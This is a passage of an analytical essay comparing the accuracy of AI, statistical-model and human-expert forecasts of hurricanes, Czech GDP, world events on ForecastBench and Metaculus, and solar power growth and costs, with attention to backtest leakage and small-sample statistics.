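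When Google announced the model in June 2025, it reported that in backtests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the five-day track forecasts were on average 140 km, or about 76 nautical miles, closer to the storms' actual positions than those of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. In the centre's 2025 figures, pooled over both oceans, DeepMind's five-day error was 134 nautical miles and that of the centre's main physics model was 157. The live lead of 23 nautical miles is less than a third of the backtested one. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ and there are only 108 overlapping cases, but the drop is in the expected direction, since backtests usually overstate performance.

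Google also reported lower wind-speed errors than the US government's leading regional hurricane model. In 2025 this was true for forecasts up to four days ahead in the Atlantic, but only up to two days ahead in the eastern Pacific.

The next such backtest to check is the European Centre's. In 2025 its AI model forecast tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its wind-speed forecasts were worse than those of a simple climatological rule. In August 2026 the model's developers added a correction that cut the wind-speed error by a factor of three in backtests on 2025 storms. Because they tested the correction on the same season that had revealed the fault, the improvement in 2026 is likely to be smaller.

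### The Czech GDP contest

On 13 November 2026 Aleš Michl, the governor of the Czech National Bank, gave a lecture at Kyoto University called *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. The bank posted an updated blog article, *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?*, on the same day. The bank's *Governor's speeches and interviews* lists Michl as one of the article's four authors, so he was reporting on a contest that he had helped to evaluate.

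EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) describes a contest in which the bank's economists and a single random forest nowcast GDP growth from the same data on the same day. The data include weekly series such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. The economists combine all of the bank's models with their own judgement. The random forest consists of 1,000 simple models, and nobody adjusts its forecast. Since 2023 the average error has been 0.21 percentage points for the economists and 0.22 for the random forest.

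This design is better than most of the backtests in earlier sections because it matches the information available to the model and the bank, and the bank made its forecasts in real time. But it covers few quarters. By November 2026, a contest that began at the start of 2023 could have covered at most 15, and one that began late that year as few as 11.

Fifteen quarters are probably too few to detect the observed gap of 0.01 points. Suppose the errors are roughly normal and the two sides' errors have a correlation of 0.9, about the same as between the Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters. The quarterly difference between their absolute errors then has a standard deviation of about 0.11 points, and its average over 15 quarters has a standard error of about 0.027, roughly three times the observed gap. That gap is also a difference between two rounded numbers, so the unrounded gap could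 be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02.

The data are consistent with no gap in accuracy, but the 95% range runs from the machine being 0.05 points more accurate to 0.07 points less accurate, so its true error could be a third higher than the economists'. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.01 points would take about 880 quarters of data, or 220 years.

A tie also means little without a naive forecast for comparison. If Czech growth stayed within a few tenths of a point of its average after 2023, predicting the average every quarter might also have produced an error near 0.2, but EconoTimes doesn't report that figure. It is also unclear whether the bank chose the random forest in 2023 or later, from several machine-learning models. If it chose later, the 0.22 error would make the random forest look slightly more accurate than it is.

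The economists' forecasts are probably not independent of the forest's either. The bank began adding machine learning to its nowcasting in 2023, and the economists use "all" its models, which presumably include the forest. If so, the other models and the economists' judgement together added no measurable accuracy to the forest's forecasts. That would help a bank decide how to spend its staff's time, but it is weak evidence of how well the economists would do unaided.

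### Will the machine soon be better?

According to EconoTimes, Michl thinks the forest alone already forecasts as well as the economists do with their full set of models, and he expects it to overtake them soon. In support of this, the forest can take in hundreds of series, and the bank can retrain it every quarter. The hurricane results also show that experts can keep doing worse than a model even when they can see its output.

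In *Nowcasting Czech GDP in real time* (2016), Marek Rusnák found that a statistical model's nowcasts were about as accurate as the Czech National Bank's over 2005–2012. He used a dynamic factor model, which summarises many monthly indicators in a few common trends, and tested it on the data vintages of the time, allowing for publication delays. Averaging the model's nowcasts with the bank's was more accurate than using either alone. In the working-paper version, *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, the model and the bank are similarly accurate up to six quarters ahead.

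*Forecasting Czech GDP Using Mixed-Frequency Data Models*, a related backtest over 2005–2014, found results more favorable to the bank. The bank's forecasts beat the models at short horizons, and some models matched or slightly beat the bank at longer ones. The model's tie with the bank since 2023 may therefore be no improvement on how models compared with the bank in 2012. The bank's economists incorporate each new model into their own forecast, which makes it hard for any model to gain a clear lead over them.

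The contest also hasn't covered a crisis yet, because it began after the pandemic and the worst of the energy shock. A random forest can't forecast a fall in output deeper than any in its training data, but an economist who reads that the government has closed the shops can.

The same contest could confirm the governor's prediction soon only if the improvement were large. By the end of 2031 it will have at most 36 quarters of data. For an 80% chance of a significant result by then, the machine's true average error would have to be about 0.16 points, compared with 0.21 for the economists.

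## AI systems against expert forecasters on questions about world events

Central banks and weather services repeatedly forecast the same few quantities, while forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask for probabilities of one-off events, for example whether a company will file to go public by March. The experts on these questions are crowds of practised users or panels of superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In 2024 several groups of researchers announced that language models had matched or beaten such forecasters. Their evidence was poor, but by the summer of 2026 later systems had matched them in live tests.

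### The claims of 2024

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Danny Halawi and colleagues, describes a system that searches for news, summarises it and averages several estimates from a language model. It compares the system's forecasts on past questions from five platforms with the combined forecast of each platform's users. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, compares the median forecast of 12 language models with that of 925 people on questions from a Metaculus tournament. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), by Long Phan and colleagues, makes the boldest claim. Their system, FiveThirtyNine, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a search engine and detailed instructions.

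| Test | Questions | Measure | System | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 914 | Brier score | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | Brier score | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Phan and colleagues | 177 | Accuracy | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| FiveThirtyNine, re-tested by Halawi | 324 | Brier score | 0.195 | 0.141 |

Halawi and colleagues reported that their system did worse than the crowd overall, with a Brier score 20% higher. They also reported that it beat the crowd in some settings, such as when the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%, where the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. Anyone who checks several subsets should expect to find a lead that small in at least one of them.

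Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference between the model crowd and the human crowd, but 31 questions were unlikely to reveal one. If the gap between the two crowds' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would extend about 0.07 either way. That margin is larger than the 0.06 by which the human crowd beat a constant forecast of 50%.

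Phan and colleagues' lead in accuracy amounts to about one question out of 177. Accuracy is also a crude measure, because it counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. When Halawi ran their code on 324 newer questions, the system's Brier score was 38% higher (worse) than the crowd's and about double its original score. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives that original score as 0.0999, or 0.0934 after a statistical adjustment to the system's probabilities.

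Part of that rise could reflect harder questions, since a Brier score depends heavily on how uncertain the events are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses 50% on the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, which is better.

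In *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting* (2024), Nikos Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch rejected that year's claims, partly because information from after the forecast date could reach the models. Paleka and colleagues later examined in detail how this happens.

### Leaks through questions and searches

Suppose a researcher in 2025 runs a backtest that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the question could only have been resolved as "no". A model that knows the test date can therefore work out the answer without forecasting.

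Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset could be inferred from their inclusion. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Because the dataset contained only questions resolved by January 2024, it could include this one only if the war had already broken out. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. If Halawi's system had answered its 3.8% perfectly, its score on the rest would have been 0.186, compared with 0.179 overall (lower is better). At 10%, the same calculation gives a difference of about 0.02. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been known by the test date.

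Writing questions afterwards from news reports leaks answers in a different way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from the same dataset. This method also leaves out questions that a forecaster could well have faced in 2024. If a company closes in early 2025, few later articles mention it, so a question about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero, is unlikely to enter the backtest.

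Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January–September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize. Such leaks occur because website owners update pages without changing the date, and because sidebars and comments show current news.

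Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine selects which ones appear. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of until the pandemic. Phan and colleagues filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, but this can introduce bias. If a newspaper predicted the wrong result and then corrected the page, removing the page also removes a misleading clue that a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh.

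Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that these flaws inflated the published scores, but they show that the scores are not enough to rule it out.

### Putting a number on the leak

A model may also have memorised an outcome in training, as the earlier section on inflation forecasts described. The usual check is to compare its scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is unreliable because scores can fall over time even without memorisation. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, a pattern auditors read as leakage. They did better because their training data was more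 current for events soon after the cutoff than for events a year later.

Zhang and Stadie also modelled how much a partial memory helps. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome. The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the honest one, so if the honest Brier score is $b_0$, the leak improves it by

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w).$$

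If a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give 30% to an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.49. If a memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, the score falls to 0.12, which is three-quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer outright. Leakage improves the score by almost nothing when the model would already have given 95% to the correct outcome. It therefore matters most on surprising events, where forecasting skill would be most impressive.

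Zhang and Stadie separate leakage from recency by comparing the model with a control whose knowledge ages in the same way but which can't have memorised the outcomes. If the model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 from before the cutoff to after it, and the control's by 0.03, the estimated leakage is 0.02. Adding 0.02 to the model's measured score on the earlier questions gives the adjusted score. A second method is to look for a jump in the score exactly at the cutoff, because the benefit of recent knowledge fades gradually while the benefit of memorised outcomes ends at once.

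One test of the methods used two copies of an open-weight Qwen model. Both copies trained on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such document per question improved this contaminated copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The methods found a jump at the right date in the contaminated copy and almost none in the other. But the jump was 0.052, about twice the true average benefit on the contaminated questions. The contaminated copy also developed a general bias towards "no", which worsened its forecasts on later questions.

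Four of the leading commercial models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with other companies' models. GPT-5.5 was one of the four, but a closer comparison with archived live forecasts from earlier GPT-5 models showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% range 0.057 to 0.124). The tests that showed no significant jump could reliably detect only leaks of roughly 0.05 or more. The best AI systems and superforecasters differ by far less than that, so even an adjusted backtest can't show which is better.

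### Copying the crowd and betting on one scenario

Recording forecasts before the outcome is known prevents the leaks described so far, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts. For example, users of the prediction market Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Any model with a search engine could find the market price and repeat it as its own forecast. Comparing that model with the crowd would then measure how well it can look up the crowd's forecast.

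Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and asked them to update their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times backtest on Federal Reserve rate decisions in which the AI system tied with market prices. The system's explanation for one forecast included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Paleka and colleagues' solution is to give every model the market price openly and score only its improvement on that price.

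Contests also reward gambling. Suppose a benchmark in September 2024 asks 100 questions about 2025, and each event has a 90% chance if one candidate wins the US presidential election and a 10% chance if the other does. If the race is even, the honest forecast is 50% on every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the first candidate will win answers 90% to all of them, and expects a score of 0.09 if that assumption is right and 0.73 if it is wrong.

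The gambler's average, 0.41, is much worse than the honest forecaster's score. But if ten entrants gamble, five on each candidate, one of them always finishes first. The winner of a human contest in 2022 admitted to having tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". Paleka and colleagues found no clear evidence that language models do this, partly because the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another. The same problem can still arise without intent, because models with different biases are in effect betting on different scenarios. Testing on several periods with separate forecast dates exposes the problem, because few gamblers are lucky in every period.

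### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, which collects forecasts from AI systems before the outcomes are known. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from forecasting platforms ("market questions"). A program generates the other half ("dataset questions") from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Forecasters give one forecast for each market question. For each dataset question, they give forecasts for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

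Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead of the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, or roughly a year of model progress. It extrapolated that models would reach parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute announced parity in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the difference from superforecasters was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

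The human baseline comes from only 39 superforecasters, who answered once, on 21 July 2024. The newest systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from that of the forecaster, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recomputed these scores as of 11 August 2026 in *The Copier Line*.

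| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | 95% range | Published-scale score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 | 75.6 |
| Copying the market price on the due date | 0 | | 72.3 |
| Copying the older price shown to forecasters | +0.008 | | 70.9 |

The top two rows differ by 0.005, less than a third of either row's margin of error, so the result is a tie. Good Judgment objected that nobody had checked whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. Forecasters on the tournament board see the market price from ten days before the due date, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The bottom rows help answer this objection, because Cassi's system would have scored about 71 or 72 if it had merely copied either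 price, so it added something of its own. The superforecasters also had the price, and at least some of them used it.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better only when each was tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus defends testing them alone because others had already singled them out in print. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it led the leaderboard, so some of its lead over the many other entries is probably luck.

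The evidence is also thinner than the number of questions suggests. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on the day their forecasts were due, so any questions about US politics were affected by the same large surprise. Dominus counts 521 resolved dataset forecasts for the superforecasters, but only the first five forecast dates had passed by August 2026, so those forecasts could come from little more than 100 separate questions. Paleka and colleagues counted 6,402 questions in ForecastBench and found that about half came from one conflict database and followed a few templates, so that half measures skill at a narrow task.

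Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, also objects that superforecasters work best in teams and update their forecasts, while ForecastBench had them work mostly alone and answer once. It cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. The objection is fair because the AI systems matched the median of individual superforecasters in 2024, which may be easier than matching a good team that has spent weeks on a question. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

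### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares humans and machines on the same questions at the same time. Developers enter bots in its seasonal FutureEval tournaments, and ten hand-picked professional forecasters, called "Pros", answer a subset of the questions. Metaculus combines the ten best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the Pros.

The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. If the bots gave 60% to an event that occurred and the Pros gave it 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score for each season.

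| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a Pro lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6. Even a 6.5-point Pro lead would be a much better result for the bots than their score a year earlier. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every Metaculus round "by a large margin", before *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September.

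The selection of the bots looks fair. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten bots with the best scores on the other questions, so no bot could make the team through luck on the 99 test questions. It also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

One season has too few questions to detect a small gap. The spring scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 seasons. The t-test behind the published ranges also assumes that the questions are independent, but a season's questions about war, tariffs or technology companies can share a cause. By the formula for overlapping countries in the IMF section, an average correlation of 0.01 between questions would reduce 99 questions to the equivalent of 50 independent ones and widen the range by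 about 40%.

The Pros remain stronger as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots' advantage comes from combining a few good ones, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1. In spring, the bot team trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0) and led on numerical ones (+3.5), but only 21 questions were numerical.

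The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone. AI systems took the top two places in the Cup that ended in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). This was the first AI win, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Bots can't win prizes in the Cup, so their developers had less reason to make risky forecasts than in a contest for money.

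However, the top of the ranking is sensitive to luck. A leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place and humans in second and third on 20 August. At least one AI system must have overtaken both humans in the final weeks. The field is also smaller than the number of entrants suggests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants, but only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The Cup shows that AI systems can beat nearly all dedicated volunteers, but FutureEval is the better test against professionals.

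Some advocates also cite trading profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relies partly on company founders' own reports of trading gains. Profits would be strong evidence, because a system that only copies the market's forecasts can't beat the market. But founders whose systems lost money have little reason to mention it, so these reports suffer from survivorship bias.

### Short questions and long horizons

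Nearly all of this evidence concerns events within a few months. The questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved between January and May 2026. Cassi's system on ForecastBench is dated 10 May 2026, so by 11 August its results could cover only about three months.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that short-range skill carries over to longer questions. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions, but a ten-year question gives no feedback for ten years. They may also learn habits that work only at short range, such as assuming that change will be slower than they expect.

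Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome". Suppose a situation has a 2% chance of ending each month. A forecast that it will continue is right 98% of the time one month ahead but only about 9% of the time ten years ahead. A forecaster who knows the monthly rate can calculate this, but a good record on monthly forecasts doesn't show that the forecaster will do so.

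If a model ties the experts at long range, it could also be because the experts have little skill there, as with the IMF's five-year growth forecasts. A long-range test therefore needs to compare the model with a naive forecast as well as a human panel.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes another gap, on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts told Alexander that the systems were still behind top superforecasters on them. Policy questions usually take this form, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. The institute is therefore testing models on the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game,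 change one thing and play on.

For ordinary questions, evidence on longer horizons will come slowly. ForecastBench's first three-year forecasts, which superforecasters and language models made in July 2024, will resolve in July 2027. The systems that reached parity in 2026 will have no three-year results until 2029.

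## Solar power: trend lines against the International Energy Agency

Few AI forecasts have run for even three years, but forecasts of energy technology go back decades, so they are a better test of long-range skill. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes solar projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Critics say that extending the past trend has long been more accurate. For solar installations they are mostly right, but the accuracy depends on which trend they extend.

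### The record

In 2015 the Energy Watch Group, a campaign group, compared the agency's projections with what had happened, and pv magazine reported the results in *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) covers a later edition of the *Outlook*. The table gives the projections in gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity.

| Edition | Projection in the main scenario | Outcome |
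|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW installed in total by 2024 | The world reached 180 GW in January 2015 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions stay below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | Analysts already expected a record 55–60 GW in 2015, and additions reached about 135 GW in 2020 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | Additions were about 135 GW in 2020 |

In November 2026 the agency forecast 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW) of new solar for 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages at least 600 GW a year, more than six times what the 2018 scenario showed for 2035. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted the whole series, and each edition starts higher than the last and then runs roughly flat. Hannam (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes a book about this pattern.

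Hoekstra's chart compares the agency's forecasts with what happened, so it doesn't show how a rival forecast would have done. A simple test starts in 2018, when additions were about 100 GW, up from 55–60 GW in 2015, which is growth of about 20% a year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a much higher long-run rate, 42.5% a year for solar energy use from 1983 to 2013.

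| Rule applied in 2018 | Additions in 2020 (GW) | Additions in 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| No growth, close to the agency's main scenario | 100 | 100 |
| Growth at the 2015–2018 rate | 145 | 440 |
| Growth at the 1983–2013 rate | 203 | 1,700 |
| Outcome, or the agency's latest forecast | 135 | 600 or more a year, on average, to 2031 |

The recent growth rate gives the best forecast for both years. The long-run rate missed the 2020 figure by 68 GW, about twice the error from assuming no growth. Anyone claiming that extrapolation beats the agency therefore has to say in advance which years to extrapolate from, and the three-year window in this table was chosen with hindsight.

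Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation shows the danger of assuming that past growth will continue. They calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it did, and warned that this was "only an extrapolation". At 42.5% a year, solar capacity would have grown from 180 GW in January 2015 to about 8,900 GW in January 2026, and would have grown by another 3,800 GW during 2026. The agency expects less than that to be added over the whole of 2026–2031. Solar's growth rate has slowed, as the agency assumed it would, but much later and much less sharply.

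### Are the scenarios forecasts?

The agency replies that it never offered its scenarios as forecasts. It says they "are not predictions" in *Understanding GEC Model scenarios*, a guide to its Global Energy and Climate Model. The Stated Policies Scenario, the present equivalent of the main scenario in the table, shows where policies already in place or under development would lead. If governments later do more, installations can exceed the scenario without any error in the model. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, made the same point in 2015 and added that the solar numbers were "on the dot" in the climate-driven scenario, which assumes strong support for solar.

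This defence is reasonable in principle, because nobody can score a conditional forecast when its condition fails. But readers use the scenarios as forecasts, and the agency has encouraged this by describing the *Outlook* as "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections" (pv magazine USA, *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth*, 2020). The defence also fails several tests.

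The first explanation is Birol's own, that weak policy assumptions made the solar projections too low. If so, the scenarios with strong policies should have been about right. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) summarises a study of every edition of the Outlook since 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenarios greatly underestimated solar. Way, Ives and colleagues also examined the agency's solar cost projections in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). They used only the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technological progress, and found the projected costs consistently too high.

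The main scenario also seems inconsistent with the agency's assumption of constant policy. Koomey notes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubled. The world had roughly 500 GW of solar by the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring the total to 2,500 GW. That is 2.3 doublings, which would make panels 40–49% cheaper at the historical rate. It is hard to see why annual installations would stay flat if policies stayed the same and panels became that much cheaper. Koomey suspects that the model contains arbitrary limits on how much solar the grid can take.

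The agency also publishes projections that it does call forecasts, and these ran low too. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years*, compares three of the agency's annual reports, which cover all renewable power. For capacity additions over 2022–2026, the agency forecast 1,092 GW in its 2020 report, 1,496 GW in 2021 and about 1,920 GW in 2022. It attributed the last increase to high fossil fuel prices and policies that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but nearly half of the two-year increase came in the 2021 report, before the invasion.

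Forecasters with no scenario to defend made similar errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 124–157 GW of new solar for 2021, and by late 2021 had raised this to 160–209 GW. Wood Mackenzie, another firm, expected additions to level off at 120–125 GW a year through 2024, a level the industry passed in 2020. Scenario design therefore can't fully explain the IEA's errors, since specialists who were trying to predict accurately also expected growth to stop.

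The agency could settle much of the argument by rerunning its old models with the policies governments later adopted, much as the Federal Reserve's economists put the actual paths of unemployment and energy prices into their inflation equation. If the projections then came close to the outcome, Birol would be right about the cause of the errors. Even so, the errors have gone in one direction for two decades, and if governments kept strengthening their support, a forecaster could have learned to expect that too.

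The agency has forecast some other parts of the energy system better than solar. The study of past editions found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate, according to pv magazine, and Way and colleagues say its projections are better for mature technologies such as fossil fuels. The claim that trend lines beat the agency applies to solar and a few other fast-growing technologies, which critics picked after the agency's forecasts for them had proved wrong.

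### Experts against models on cost

Most systematic tests have examined costs, for which longer records exist. In the models tested, cost usually falls by a fixed percentage either each year (the general form of Moore's law) or each time cumulative production doubles (Wright's law).

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021), researchers took forecasts made at various dates for six energy technologies and compared them with actual costs in 2019. One set came from structured interviews in which experts gave a range of likely costs. The other came from four versions of the two rules. The models did better on two measures:

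- Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.
- Their median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

Both approaches gave median cost forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies, as costs fell faster than either the experts or the historical trend implied. Meng and colleagues think widespread policy support changed the whole energy sector. They also found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models in forecasts for 2030, which suggests overconfidence is still a problem.

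Six technologies is a small sample. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would be too high 11% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the technologies share policies and markets. The test also covered at most ten years. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the research institute CMCC, Meng and her co-authors say the result shouldn't count as evidence that models are better in most cases.

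Climate-policy models did much worse than either group. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 scenarios from nine modelling teams. Solar investment costs fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020 in these scenarios, and by less than 6% a year in every scenario. Actual costs fell by 15% a year, which cut them by 80% over the decade rather than the 23% implied by the average. One forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010 and based on Wright's law, was far more accurate than any of the agency's or the climate modellers' projections of the time. Because it was published in advance, that forecast is better evidence than a backtest, though it concerns only one technology.

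### How the error band widens

Farmer and Lafond ran a much larger pseudo out-of-sample test, which they call hindcasting. For each technology and year, they took the average change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years, extended it up to 20 years ahead and measured the error. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies.

They treat cost as a random walk with drift. It tends to fall by a steady percentage, but each year's surprise permanently shifts the level from which the next year starts. If $K$ is the standard deviation of the yearly surprises, $m$ the number of past changes used to estimate the trend and $\tau$ the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

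$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term is the sum of future surprises. The second is the error in the estimated trend, which grows with the square of the horizon because a slightly wrong slope moves the line further from the true trend every year.

The actual errors were larger than this formula predicts because a surprise in one year tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond added a correction, and the corrected formula matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. They applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The data covered 33 years of price changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a $K$ of 0.15. The table shows how to calculate the band two standard deviations either side of the forecast, which should contain the price about 95% of the time.

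| Year | Central forecast ($ per watt) | Band: multiply or divide by | Resulting range ($ per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 0.55 – 1.01 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 0.19 – 1.28 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 4.3 | 0.07 – 1.29 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 7.9 | 0.02 – 1.18 |

The central forecast puts the price of solar panels in 2030 at 82% below the 2013 price, but the top of the forecast range is above the 2013 price. Farmer and Lafond estimate about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The range is wider with fewer past price changes. Under the uncorrected formula, the ten-year range is a factor of about 3 with 33 past changes and a factor of more than 5 with five changes.

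Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of these two rules is badly wrong, the other usually is too, and in the same direction, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

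### Which technologies are in the data

Solar is a famous example of successful extrapolation because its trend lasted. A fair test of extrapolation would also include trends that broke.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The filter removed six of the ten energy series, including crude oil, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear electricity, and kept geothermal, wind and two kinds of solar. US nuclear costs had generally risen by a factor of two or three. Farmer and Lafond disclose the filter and say they were interested in technologies that are improving.

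The filter does no harm for a technology such as crude oil, which never showed a downward trend to extrapolate. The problem is technologies whose costs fell for years and then rose again, which could fail a test on their whole history even though a forecaster would have trusted the trend midway. Farmer and Lafond applied the filter to the full history of each series, which no forecaster had at the time. They got similar results on random halves of the 53 technologies, but that can't show how the excluded 13 would have changed the results. A better design would include a technology whenever the data up to the forecast date show improvement, and keep scoring it whatever happens next.

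Some breaks remain in the data, and at long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, the opposite of the error Meng and colleagues found in recent energy technologies. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias for horizons up to 11 years.

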